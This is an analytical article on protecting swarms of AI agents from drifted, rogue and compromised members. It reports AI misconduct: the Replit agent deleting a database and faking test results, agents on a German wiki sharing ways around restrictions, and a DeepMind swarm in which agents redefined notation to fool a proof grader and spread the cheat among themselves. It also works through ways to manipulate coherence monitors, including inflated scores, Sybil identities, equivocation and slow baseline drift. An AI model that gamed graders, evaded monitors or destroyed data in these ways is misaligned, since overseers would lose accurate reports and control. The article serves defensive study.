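# Protecting a group of AI agents from drifted, rogue and compromised members: isolation, signed messages and outlier detection

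## Which agents go wrong, and what the group relies on

An AI agent is a program, usually with a large language model at its core, that pursues a goal in steps. It observes its environment, plans, calls tools such as a web browser or a database, and keeps some memory of what it did. A robot's controller can also fit this description. Agents also send messages to other agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) treats this, like tool use, as a way for an agent to change its environment. A group of agents that work in parallel and can influence one another is a swarm, whether or not one of them is in charge.

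Swarms let a developer divide work among specialised agents, but they also create a security problem that a lone agent does not have. The members rely on one another's output, and the people who run the swarm often rely on a measure of how well members agree. One member that goes wrong can both mislead its peers and distort that measure.

### A typical group

*Agentic AI* (2025) is a catalogue of threats from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. In its reference design, a group differs from a single agent because its agents can communicate with one another and it may include a coordinating agent that assigns subtasks. In an example from software operations, the coordinator oversees one agent that plans deployments, another that monitors performance, and a third that rolls back a release when the system's feedback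 shows that this is needed.

Workers often share a memory too, such as a database or a set of files that any of them can read and several can write to. Messages and memory entries are mostly plain text. A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, with no firm boundary between them, so it can treat a sentence in another agent's report as an instruction. OWASP identifies this missing boundary as the weakness that attackers exploit when they redirect an agent's plans.

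An aggregator then turns the agents' reports into one decision. It can be a program, a fixed rule or another agent. Suppose five workers each check an invoice and return a verdict with a confidence score. The aggregator calculates the share of workers that agree, or averages their scores. If the result is above a threshold, the payment goes out. Otherwise, the group tries again or calls a person. A number like this, which measures how closely agents agree with one another or with their instructions, is called a coherence signal.

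OWASP recommends a consensus check among several agents before mission-critical decisions. But according to its catalogue, an attacker can forge consensus messages so that the group goes ahead when it should stop, or create artificial disagreement until the group is too unreliable to use. If the group relies on a plain average of its members' reports, a single extreme report may be enough to shift the result.

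### Faulty, drifted, compromised and rogue agents

A faulty agent follows the rules but makes errors. In OWASP's example, an agent misreads an anomaly in a financial transaction as legitimate, and the agents downstream validate that reading and act on it. Asking a second agent is a good remedy as long as it errs independently of the first, which is less likely if both run on the same model.

A drifted agent has gradually moved away from its instructions without an attacker's involvement. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) describes a financial analysis agent whose reports shift from the language of risk towards the language of opportunity, though nobody has told it to change its tone or retrained the model. Each report may look fine compared with the one before it. Rath attributes the drift to three causes: stale material fills the model's context (the text it has in view at each step), the inputs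 grow less like its training data, and its earlier outputs are fed back to it as inputs, so one wordy answer makes the next more likely to be wordy.

A compromised agent is one that an outsider controls after getting in through its inputs, memory, code or keys. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) cites EchoLeak, an attack in which hidden prompts in the inputs made an AI assistant leak data without any visible sign. An attacker with the agent's keys doesn't need to trick the language model. OWASP describes an attacker who finds a long-lived access token in badly configured cloud storage and impersonates the agent across a company's services until somebody revokes the token.

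A rogue agent pursues something outside its authorised task, whatever the cause. The usual example is the coding agent from Replit, a software development platform. According to OWASP, the agent hallucinated a fake database, deleted the real one, and produced false test results that hid the failure. The results misled the people who read them, whether or not the agent intended to deceive.

"Rogue agents" is also the tenth entry in OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of the most serious security risks published in December 2025. Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who led the work on the list, describe the entry in their launch post as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", with Replit as the example. OWASP's threat catalogue of the same month instead defines rogue agents as malicious or compromised ones. It puts misaligned behaviour without malicious input under a separate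 heading and the Replit incident under supply-chain attacks, attributing the incident to poor separation of test and production systems and to tools without a sandbox. A defender therefore can't learn much about what went wrong from the label alone. Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a training lesson from a security company, defines the category more clearly, as what happens once nobody can rely on the agent to keep to its declared goals, whatever the original trigger. On that reading, an agent can easily be both "rogue", which describes its conduct, and "compromised", which describes a cause.

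An example from Snyk shows how these kinds can overlap. Indexer, a fictional agent, catalogues documents from a set of approved repositories. It reads a planted page, written like an ordinary internal memo, that recommends broader coverage and treats reader engagement as the best sign of value. Indexer keeps indexing, but it now follows links outside the approved repositories and marks seldom-read documents, including security advisories, as low in relevance. Other agents build on its index, and a compliance review misses a known vulnerability because nobody can find the document that describes it. The planted page compromised Indexer, its behaviour looks like drift, and the result is a rogue agent, yet no step broke a permission. According to SC Media, the Top 10 also warns that a rogue agent may behave deceptively even though each of its actions appears legitimate.

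What matters most to the defender is whether the bad agent adapts to the monitor. A drifted agent does not, so the monitor catches more of its behaviour if the operators tighten a threshold. An attacker who learns of the threshold will stay just below it. OWASP lists a malicious agent that copies the interaction style and decisions of a legitimate one, another that changes its identity from platform to platform, and an attacker who adds small sub-goals so slowly that the result looks like drift. A detector that does well on drifted agents may therefore do badly against attackers, and a test with random errors shows even less about how it would handle them. Rogue agents with no attacker behind them fall in between. Most probably do not adapt, but the false test results at Replit still had the effect of concealment.

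Since a defender seldom knows which kind of failure to expect, designers of distributed systems have long planned for a worst case that covers them all, the Byzantine agent. Such an agent may do anything: send errors, stay silent, cooperate for weeks and then stop, or tell one peer "approve" and another "reject". The name comes from a puzzle about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. A defence that holds against Byzantine agents also holds against any mix of faulty, drifted, rogue and compromised ones, but only if they make up a limited share of the group. When agents read the same memory, a single false entry can push the group past that limit. In another of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker writes a false refund policy into the shared memory of a customer service system, and every agent that consults it starts to apply the policy.

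### Agreement with one another, agreement with the instructions

The refund case shows that a coherence signal can be high even when the agents are wrong, because agents that all apply the same false policy agree perfectly. Suppose four agents review changes to a program and are instructed to reject any change without tests, but after some weeks all four approve such changes. A signal that compares their verdicts with each other is at its maximum, while one that compares the verdicts with the instructions is near zero. Swarm-level divergence is this drift of the whole group away from its instructions, and a measure of mutual agreement cannot detect it when the members move together. If one agent still insisted on tests, the measure would flag that agent.

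Checking whether agents agree with each other is popular because their reports already exist and a program can compare them. Checking whether they followed their instructions is harder, because somebody has to interpret the instructions and judge the work against them. OWASP suggests using another model to check each agent and flag large departures from the agent's goals. This helps, but the checking model can fail in some of the same ways as the agents it checks. Snyk raises this problem about "watchdog" agents, and advises giving them a narrow job, simple reasoning and no power to do anything except raise an alarm.

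The phrase "emergent misalignment" has two senses. In research on single models, it means that narrow fine-tuning, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly, even on subjects unrelated to code. In research on agent groups, it means harmful behaviour that nobody instructed. Chu uses it in this second sense, for harm that may build up without any attack, and notes more generally that individually authorised actions can combine to cause harm in agent systems. A developer can look for the first kind by testing a model alone, because it is in that model's weights. The second kind may appear only when agents interact. Both can occur together if all the members are copies of one badly fine-tuned model.

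### Measuring drift

Rath has made the most explicit attempt so far to quantify drift in groups of agents, and sorts it into three types. Semantic drift is departure from the original intent of the task, as with the financial reports. Coordination drift is a breakdown in how the agents work together. For example, a router, the agent that assigns tasks, comes to favour certain workers, so queues form behind them while specialists sit idle. Behavioural drift occurs when an agent adopts a strategy it did not start with. Rath's example is a compliance agent that begins to store intermediate results in the chat history instead of the intended memory tool, which clutters its context.

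The Agent Stability Index combines twelve measures in four categories. Rath scales each measure from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect stability, averages the three measures in each category, and adds up the averages with fixed weights:

$$\mathrm{ASI} = 0.30\,\bar{C} + 0.25\,\bar{T} + 0.25\,\bar{I} + 0.20\,\bar{B}$$

| Category | Weight | The three measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency ($\bar{C}$) | 0.30 | similarity of answers to equivalent inputs over time; similarity of reasoning steps; match between predicted and actual accuracy |
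| Tool usage ($\bar{T}$) | 0.25 | how often the agent picks each tool; the order of its calls; the parameter values it passes |
| Inter-agent coordination ($\bar{I}$) | 0.25 | share of joint decisions with a unanimous or supermajority vote; messages needed to hand over a task; how far each agent keeps to its own type of task |
| Behavioural boundaries ($\bar{B}$) | 0.20 | variation in the length of answers; new kinds of error; share of interactions that a human overrides or corrects |

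Rath uses the first 20 interactions as the baseline, then computes the index over a rolling window of 50 interactions. The alarm goes off when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

Most of the measures compare the group with its baseline, so the index can detect a whole group drifting together, which checking whether members agree with each other cannot. But a group that misread its instructions from the first day would score as stable, and a group whose task had legitimately changed would score as drifting. Only the rate of human corrections comes close to measuring whether the work still matches what the operators wanted, and it makes up just a fifteenth of the total weight. If all three coordination measures fell to zero while every other measure stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, and the alarm would not go off because it requires a value below 0.75.

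Rath's main result is that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. This comes from a simulation of 847 workflows, with behaviour modelled on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it is not direct evidence about deployed systems. "Detectable" means an index below 0.85, a milder condition than the alarm. A quarter of the cases fell below 0.85 within 52 interactions, almost as soon as the first window of 50 could fill, so the median may depend a good deal on how Rath set up the simulation. The discussion of limitations refers to data from financial services and to observation windows of up to 18 months. Those months were also simulated, although the wording suggests that someone watched real agents for that long.

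The same caution applies to the figures on damage. Stable systems had a task success rate of 87.3% and 0.31 human interventions per task, compared with 50.6% and 0.98 in drifted ones. But human intervention is one of the twelve components of the index that classifies systems as stable or drifted, so some of that gap results from the classification itself. Coordination among the simulated agents stayed fairly steady for about 200 interactions and then fell sharply, long after the index as a whole had begun to fall. If this held up in practice, an operator who watched only whether the agents agreed would notice the trouble late. But Rath also writes that all four categories declined roughly linearly over the first 300 interactions, which is hard to reconcile with coordination staying steady for the first 200.

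### The defences in order

Defenders start with isolation, which limits what an agent can reach, change and say before anything has gone wrong. These limits are set outside the agent. The next protection is a digital signature, a value made with a secret key that proves which key holder issued a message and that nobody has altered it since. Attestation adds signed evidence, usually from hardware, of which software is running. A correctly signed message can still be false, so the aggregator needs robust aggregation, a way of combining reports that prevents a limited number of bad ones from changing the result much. Outlier detection then flags agents whose messages or actions differ from those of their peers or from their own past behavior. Quarantine cuts off a flagged agent, and the operators can start to repair the memory, files and decisions it has touched.

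## How bad reports distort a measure of agreement

How far a bad report can move a coherence signal depends on the formula behind it.

### Formulas for a coherence signal

The simplest signal is an average of self-reported scores. If each of $N$ agents reports a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 for how well a plan fits the instructions, the signal is

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i$$

Nothing in this formula checks a score against the agent's actual work. Mean pairwise similarity uses the outputs instead. A program compares the outputs $o_i$ and $o_j$ of every pair of agents, gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1, and takes the average:

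$$P=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sim}(o_i,o_j)$$

For text, the comparison usually relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to passages so that similar meanings get similar numbers. Measures based on shared words do poorly. Melegassi (2026), in *MVPS AI-Coherence Extension*, gives the example of four copies of a language model that all name Paris as the capital of France, two in English and two in French. Such a measure puts their coherence below 0.3, although they agree completely. Embeddings fix this, but Melegassi warns that if every comparison uses the same embedding model, that model's errors affect them all.

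When agents choose from a set of answers, the signal can be the share of votes for the most popular one, where $a_i$ is the answer of agent $i$:

$$V=\max_a \frac{\#\{i : a_i=a\}}{N}$$

A common variant weights each vote by the confidence that the agent reports.

An operator can also measure how far the group is from normal. This takes a record of several signals during ordinary work, which gives their mean $\mu$ and their covariance $\Sigma$ (how much they vary, separately and together). The distance of the current reading $x$ from that baseline is

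$$D^2=(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

With a single signal, $D^2$ is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. Melegassi's basic version tracks three signals, with a warning when $D^2$ reaches 7.81 and an alarm at 11.34. If normal readings followed a bell curve, their $D^2$ would exceed those values 5% and 1% of the time.

Some signals measure the worst case instead of the average. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026) measures disagreement as the largest gap between any two honest agents. Researchers can compute this because they planted the attackers, but an operator doesn't know which agents are honest. If the operator includes every agent, one extreme report can set the value. The software monitor documented in Anulum's *Swarm-level coherence* splits each agent's output into claims, compares them with the claims of earlier agents, and computes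 1 minus the share of claims that conflict. It halts the swarm at the first sufficiently strong contradiction.

### Nine agents and a threshold

Suppose nine agents score how well a plan fits their instructions, and work stops if the average is below 0.65. Seven honest agents report 0.55, 0.57, 0.58, 0.60, 0.61, 0.63 and 0.64. Their average is 0.597, so work should stop. The other two agents have gone bad and report 1.00. This raises the average of all nine to 0.687, so work continues even though every honest agent scored the plan below the threshold.

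If $b$ bad agents all report a score $r$ and the honest agents average $m$, the bad reports move the signal by

$$S-m=\frac{b}{N}\,(r-m)$$

In the example, the two attackers raise the average by 2/9 of 0.403, the gap between the honest average and 1, or 0.090. Their influence depends on their share of the group and on how far the scale extends beyond the honest scores. If the scale had no upper end, one agent could raise the average to any level by reporting a large enough number. Because the scale ends at 1, a single bad agent with the same seven honest ones would fall just short of the threshold, with an average of 0.6475. Two bad agents need to report only 0.835 each, so a pair of reports at 0.84 would also keep the work going and would look much less suspicious than two perfect scores.

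An operator who also tracked pairwise similarity would have a better chance of noticing the bad reports. If the similarity of two scores is 1 minus the difference between them, the seven honest agents have a mean pairwise similarity of 0.96. Adding the two reports of 1.00 lowers it to 0.82, even though they raise the plan's average score. The subtler pair of reports at 0.84 lowers the similarity only to 0.88, which might pass for ordinary disagreement. The median of all nine scores is 0.61 in both cases, still below the threshold, which is one reason to prefer medians to averages.

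The same two agents can also stop work that should continue. Suppose the honest agents score a sound plan at 0.70, 0.72, 0.74, 0.75, 0.76, 0.78 and 0.80, which average 0.75. Two scores of zero lower the average of all nine to 0.583, and the work stops. Any two scores that average less than 0.30 would also stop it.

With these numbers, two bad agents can keep work going whenever the honest average is at least 0.55, and can stop it whenever the honest average is below about 0.836. Between those values, the two bad agents decide the outcome even though the other seven are honest. False stops are also a security risk, because an attacker who can cause them at will can make the check so tiresome that the operators lower the threshold or turn it off.

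Monitors that halt at the first contradiction are especially easy to abuse in this way, because one false claim from one agent can trigger a halt. Anulum's monitor also treats earlier agents' claims as established, so if a bad agent goes first, a truthful agent that contradicts it appears to be at fault. Anulum reports a perfect score for halting on its own test cases, but the test used a fixed stand-in for the model that judges whether two claims conflict. The result shows that the halting mechanism works, but it doesn't show that the monitor can recognise a contradiction.

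### Other ways to move the signal

**Inflated confidence.** Weighting votes by reported confidence lets every agent choose its own weight. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested the effect on CP-WBFT, an earlier method in which agents favour answers whose senders report high confidence. Each group had four strong agents running on GPT-5, two weaker ones running on GPT-4o, and one adversary that always claimed a confidence of 1.0. On 30 commonsense questions, in a group where every agent could message every other, average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3% after the agents exchanged answers. The GPT-5 agents fell from 85% to 17%, and the GPT-4o agents from 72% to 17%.

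The strong and weak agents ended at the same low accuracy, which would happen if they had all adopted the same answers. In that case, a measure of agreement would have been near its maximum when the group was most often wrong.

In a simple weighted vote, one agent with a weight of 1.0 can't beat six agents that agree with weights of 0.5. The damage probably came from agents repeatedly deferring to whichever answer was sent with the highest claimed confidence. The damage was smaller on a set of 100 maths problems, where the group used older models and accuracy fell from 52.7% to 42.3%. Lee and colleagues were promoting their own method, in which each agent scores the answers it receives and ignores the confidence the senders claim. On the commonsense questions, accuracy with that method was 69.5% both before and after the exchange.

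**Duplicate identities.** An attacker can register one agent under several names, which is called a Sybil attack. The two perfect scores in the nine-agent example could come from a single program with two identities, and with eight identities it would outvote the seven honest agents. Copies also agree perfectly with one another, so they add pairs with a similarity of 1 to the pairwise measure. Any guarantee that assumes a limited share of bad agents therefore depends on a reliable count of separate agents. Melegassi makes a similar point about impersonation. Unless the aggregator can check who sent a report, an attacker can forge any value, and the assumption that fewer than half of the reporters are bad no longer means much.

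In a group without a central aggregator, each agent may collect the scores and compute the average itself. The two bad agents can then send 1.00 to some of the honest agents and 0.00 to the rest. Agents that receive the high scores compute 0.687 and continue, while the others compute 0.464 and stop. The honest agents can't detect the problem unless they compare the messages they received.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, restate the classical result on this problem. In a fully connected network where messages arrive reliably and in step, agents can reach exact agreement despite $B$ Byzantine members if and only if

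$$N\ge 3B+1$$

By that rule, a group of nine agents can tolerate two bad members. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable procedure exists, and plain averaging is not such a procedure.

**Withheld reports.** The effect of silence depends on how the aggregator treats a missing score. If it waits for every agent, one silent agent can hold up the work indefinitely. If it counts a missing score as zero, silence has the same effect as a vote to stop. If it averages whatever arrives, an attacker who controls the channel can shift the average by dropping selected reports from honest agents. In the example above, one bad agent reporting 1.00 alongside seven honest agents brought the average only to 0.6475, too low for work to continue. If a compromised relay also drops the honest score of 0.55, the average of the remaining seven reports is 0.661, and work continues.

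Distance from the baseline is only useful if the baseline stays normal. Melegassi's basic version recalculates the baseline over the previous 30 seconds, so a slow enough change becomes part of it. Suppose a group's agreement is normally 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a bad agent lowers it by 0.01 per window. Each step gives a $D^2$ of only 0.25 when measured against the previous window. After 20 windows, agreement has fallen to 0.55 without setting off an alarm, though $D^2$ measured against the original baseline would be 100.

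A fixed baseline like Rath's avoids this problem but raises false alarms when the task itself changes. The classical guarantees for Byzantine agents depend on how many members are bad, however slowly each one turned. Chu therefore seems to go too far in arguing that gradual misbehaviour and a changing number of compromised agents make these guarantees inapplicable to groups of language models. The objection applies better to detectors that wait for a sudden change, and to designs that assume a fixed number of bad agents and then let misbehaviour spread past that number.

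### A proposed measure and its weak points

Melegassi's paper proposes a way to compute coherence among AI systems and considers how dishonest reporters could affect the result. It extends Multi-Vantage Path Synchrony (MVPS), a network monitoring scheme in which several observers watch the same route and a program calculates how far their observations agree. The extension applies this to copies of a language model that answer the same prompt. It compares the meaning of their answers, the patterns of attention inside the models (which parts of the text they draw on), and how stable the answers remain when someone rephrases the prompt. The stability comparison is meant to catch copies that all agree on something false.

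The document is an Internet-Draft with no official standing. Anyone can submit such a working paper to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Melegassi, who works at Catellix, submitted it as an individual in May 2026, and it will expire on 28 November 2026 unless a new version replaces it. A companion draft, *Real-World Measurement of the Infrastructure-Cognitive Coupling Matrix R_cross* (Melegassi, 2026), followed in June. It cites a version 01 of the May paper, but it adds to that paper and does not replace it. The IETF's page lists the companion as an individual draft outside any of its publication streams.

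The May draft describes two attacks that correspond to the false stop and the false "continue" in the nine-agent example. In the first, one of five observers reports a network origin that none of the others has seen. Melegassi argues that this can make coherence fall from about 1 to about 0 in one step. In the draft's worked example, which uses synthetic data, coherence falls only to about 0.45, but this is still enough to trigger a critical alarm and send an operator looking for a failure that doesn't exist.

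Melegassi's general argument mistakenly claims that the false report brings the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the averaged observations and the honest ones close to its maximum of 1. The false report has only a fifth of the weight in that average, and a direct calculation gives a divergence of about 0.11.

A bad observer can cause a false "continue" by continuing to report normal conditions during a real incident. With five observers, this hides a fifth of the change in the average and delays the alarm. Melegassi says the delay grows with the number of observers, which is doubtful because a single observer has less weight in a larger group. The draft proposes replacing the average with a geometric median, a kind of middle point for many-dimensional data, and admitting only observers whose identity the aggregator can verify.

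Melegassi's tests with real data are small and provide little evidence about dishonest reporters. The language-model test made 200 calls to one model with about 3 billion parameters, and compared ordinary prompts with prompts meant to elicit fabricated answers. Coherence of meaning averaged 1.00 on the ordinary prompts and 0.41 on the others. The test had no dishonest observer. It also does not fit the draft's definition of a shared falsehood well, because that definition requires the copies to agree and their coherence to stay high. The copies in the test disagreed when they made things up, which is much easier for a monitor to detect.

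The June measurement covered 100 requests to a commercial service. The correlation between response time and answer length was 0.45, or 0.34 when Melegassi looked at a single model. Longer answers generally take longer to generate, so this is weak evidence that network conditions affect a model's output. It also does not show how well any of the coherence measures would withstand an attack.

### When the agents respond to one another

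The honest scores stay fixed in the nine-agent example, but agents in a real swarm read one another's reports and revise their own, so a bad agent can also change what the honest ones report. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) studied this with a simple game. Each honest agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent sends all the others a proposed number and a reason for it, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeds if all honest agents then hold the same number and one of them started with it. No agent gains anything from one number over another, so they have no reason to resist agreeing.

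Only 41.6% of 600 games with no bad agents succeeded. These games used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in groups of 4, 8 and 16. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the smaller one in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Mentioning in the prompt that bad agents might exist, although there were none, lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1% and about doubled the time the agents took to converge.

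Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four attackers to a group of eight honest agents, all running on the larger model, and played 25 games in each setting. They instructed the attackers to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. A single attacker made the success rate collapse. Most failed games ran out of time, and the groups rarely settled on an invalid number, so the attack worked like the false stop in the nine-agent example.

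These attackers were weaker than the Byzantine agents of theory, because they had to send everyone the same message and could not forge identities or block messages. Their votes alone could not keep the game from ending either, since eight honest votes out of twelve still made the required two thirds. They must have kept the honest agents from converging mainly through the numbers they proposed and the reasons they gave.

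More than half of the games without attackers ended without agreement, so a lack of agreement is poor evidence of an attack. The exact rates may not carry over to other systems, because Berdoz and colleagues tested one attack strategy and two small models from the same family. The difference between the two models' results suggests that stronger models would agree more often, but not that they would resist an attacker.

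Anand and Pappas found similar failures with another small model, Llama-3.2-3B. They used 15 honest agents and told some attackers to push the numbers up and others to push them down, so that the honest agents would split into camps. By the classical rule, 15 honest agents can reach agreement despite up to seven attackers. With six attackers, the group failed in all 30 games, whether it had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. With two attackers, the success rate varied between 10% and 70% from one batch of ten games to the next, so small differences in these results mean little. When a program removed the most extreme proposals before the honest agents saw them, the group reached agreement in almost every game. The failures are consistent with the theorem, because it concerns the best procedure agents could follow, and these agents had only a prompt telling them to move towards the bulk of the other proposals.

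## How misbehaviour spreads from one agent to others

Removing an agent that disrupts a vote ends the damage, but misbehaviour that other agents have copied can continue after the first agent is gone. One agent finds a way round a rule, a second reads about it or sees it work, and soon several use it, including some that would never have found it alone. The number of bad agents can then exceed the limit on which the classical guarantees depend, even without an attacker.

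### Routes from agent to agent

Misbehaviour spreads most directly through messages. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier laboratory attacks that spread this way. In Agent Smith, researchers put a doctored image into one agent's memory, and it spread through a simulated population as the agents interacted in pairs. Prompt Infection used text that copied itself from agent to agent.

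A message can also spread just because it is useful. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes agents, apparently OpenAI's, that were supposed to read the web but not write to it. They found a way to post on an obscure German wiki and left about 18,000 messages there, asking for answers, pooling results and sharing ways around their restrictions.

Misbehaviour can spread through shared memory and files even when the sender and reader never run at the same time, as the false refund policy did in OWASP's example. Some of these routes are accidental. Wu and colleagues examined 14 set-ups for testing agents, in which operators run many agents in parallel and treat each run as independent. With the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent, two supposedly separate containers joined the same network, and a program in one could read a file from the other. In the scoring software for SWE-bench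 Pro, a coding benchmark, one attempt could overwrite another's results. No language model took part in these checks, and the researchers supplied the network address themselves, so the checks show that a route exists but not whether an agent would find it.

Imitation needs no advice from anyone. If a log or message board shows what the other agents are doing, an agent can copy them.

Misbehaviour can also spread through training, which is slower and changes the model itself. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected statements about itself from a copy of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning on unpopular aesthetic preferences. They then fine-tuned a clean copy on those statements. Averaged over four tests, the clean copy became slightly more misaligned than the source. The increase came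 from tests of willingness to act badly, such as by disabling a monitor or framing a colleague. Fine-tuning on statements from an unmodified GPT-4.1 had no similar effect. The experiment covered one model and one dataset, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

Bad traits can also spread through training data that looks harmless. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) cites research on "subliminal learning", in which a model trained on another model's output picks up that model's traits, even though the output never mentions them. A filter that searches the text for bad content would miss such traits.

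### An epidemic model

Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab (September 2026) use terms from epidemiology to distinguish being exposed to a bad plan from adopting it. A susceptible agent has a clean context. An exposed agent has received a bad plan but has not acted on it. An infected agent carries out the plan or passes it on. A recovered agent has corrected itself, or somebody has cut it off or reset it. Moving between these states changes only the text in an agent's context, not the model's weights, and recovery gives no lasting immunity.

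The first case needs no attacker. An agent with a legitimate task comes up with a prohibited shortcut, which Wu and colleagues call an accidental mutation. If this happens with probability $p$ at each decision, the chance of at least one case in $M$ decisions is

$$P=1-(1-p)^M$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000, a swarm of 100 agents that each make 200 decisions has an 86% chance of producing at least one case. The formula assumes that decisions are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model with the same prompt, since they may go wrong together.

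What happens next depends on how many further agents each infected agent converts. In the simplest version of the model, that number is

$$R=c\,t\,q$$

where $c$ is the number of agents it contacts per step, $t$ is the number of steps for which it stays active, and $q$ is the chance that a contacted agent adopts the behaviour. With 2 contacts a step, 2 steps of activity and a 0.4 chance of adoption, each case leads to 1.6 new ones on average. Those lead to 2.56, then 4.1, and after five rounds the expected total is about 26 agents.

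Luck matters early on. If an agent has an independent 0.4 chance of converting each of its four contacts, the first agent converts nobody 13% of the time, and the whole chain eventually dies out in about 23% of cases. An operator who has seen one bad idea die out therefore can't conclude that the next one will.

Halving any of the three factors lowers $R$ to 0.8. The behaviour then dies out after an expected total of five cases, however large the swarm is. Limits on communication reduce $c$, self-correction and quarantine reduce $t$, and training agents to reject bad plans reduces $q$. Wu and colleagues point out that making first cases rarer reduces none of these factors, so outbreaks become less frequent but spread as easily as before.

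The formula assumes that every contact reaches an agent that has not yet met the behaviour. In a small group, agents soon run out of new peers, so growth slows. A shared file increases the spread, because other agents keep reading it for the first time after the agent that wrote it has stopped.

### How readily agents continue a bad plan

Wu and colleagues tested whether a model would adopt another's misbehaviour, using RogueHandoff-20, a benchmark of 20 scenarios on subjects such as software releases, refunds and medical privacy. In each scenario, the agent has two tools for inspecting the situation, one for a prohibited action, and one for completing the work safely. The researchers gave a malicious request to a version of the Qwen model with weakened refusals, which made both inspections and issued the prohibited call. They froze the record before the call took effect, presented it to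 another model as that model's own session history, and told it to continue. A protected log showed whether the second model then took the prohibited action.

They ran the same scenarios with an ordinary task and, separately, with only the malicious request. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model took the prohibited action.

| Model | Ordinary task | Malicious request alone | Inherited bad plan |
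|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Models that did almost no harm on ordinary tasks did a great deal when they inherited a bad plan. But the inherited record includes the malicious request, so the last column combines the effects of obeying a bad request and continuing a bad plan. The gap between the last two columns, 5 to 45 percentage points, is a better measure of what the plan itself added. With one run per scenario, that gap is convincing for DeepSeek and the larger GLM model, less so for GLM-5.3 Flash, and indistinguishable from chance for Qwen, which obeyed the request so often that the plan had little room to increase the harm. The ordinary-task figures are also uncertain, because a model that does no harm in 20 tries could still have a true harm rate of nearly 14%.

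Adoption rates of 0.40 and 0.95 would give 1.6 and 3.8 new cases per case in the formula above. Wu and colleagues rightly warn against reading their results this way. An agent normally gets a peer's plan as a message or a file, which it may trust less than its own session history.

The researchers also cut the inherited record off at about a quarter, a half and three quarters of its length. DeepSeek did harm in 85% of scenarios with the full record and in none of the 60 runs with a partial one. However, it did not safely complete the task in any of those 60 runs. It timed out in 22 and left 38 unresolved. GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in 6 of the 22 partial runs where the record ended with a complete tool call, and in none of the 38 where it broke off during reasoning or ordinary text. A ready-made action may therefore spread more easily than an argument for it, although the researchers did not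 vary the two separately.

### One hundred agents and a flawed grader

In *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Google DeepMind, September 2026), the agents came up with a bad plan themselves, whereas Wu and colleagues had supplied one in their experiment. Paglieri and colleagues wanted to see how a swarm collaborates. They gave 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean 4, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. The problems ranged from easy ones to conjectures that nobody has proved.

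The agents could post on a public board, message one another directly, and read a shared library to which the platform added every proof that passed the grader. Their instructions prohibited attempts to bypass verification, with a penalty of zero credit. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, only the grader enforced that rule.

The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had solved 37 problems honestly. Then an agent called prover-theta submitted an answer with nested parentheses, which the grader cut short, so the check failed. The agent got round this by defining a helper name elsewhere in the file. It then noticed a much more serious flaw. The grader blocked only four Lean commands, which did not include the one for defining local notation. An agent could therefore leave the text of a conjecture unchanged but redefine its symbols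 to make the statement trivially true, much as a student could "prove" that 2 + 2 = 5 by declaring "5" to be another name for 4. The grader checked the text, which had not changed, and accepted the proof.

Prover-theta saved the trick in its memory as a breakthrough for future runs, and the trick spread through the library, where fake proofs now appeared beside genuine ones. Agents looking for good techniques figured out how the fakes worked, copied the method into their own notes and later passed it on in messages. The swarm "solved" all 34 remaining problems in 27 minutes, at about twice its earlier pace. An operator who tracked only the number of accepted proofs would have thought this was the best half hour of the run.

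Nine of the 100 agents ignored the rule and cheated, and another five refused at first but cheated later. Twenty-four objected, and 62 never noticed. According to Clark, the five who gave in changed their minds because they saw fake proofs pass without penalty. The Next Web quotes one agent's conclusion that the threat "now appears to be a bluff". Each problem also closed for good once any agent had submitted an accepted proof, so the honest agents kept losing problems they were still working on. Holding out therefore made less sense as more agents cheated.

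Among the objectors, Prover-beta audited the library, warned three peers directly, filed bug reports demanding disqualifications, and stopped proving anything until somebody restored the rules. Prover-rho, another objector, confirmed on a file of its own that the trick worked but declined to use it. It warned everyone on the public board, reported the flaw and left the simulation. Several objectors and two of the agents that had switched to cheating proposed technical fixes to the grader.

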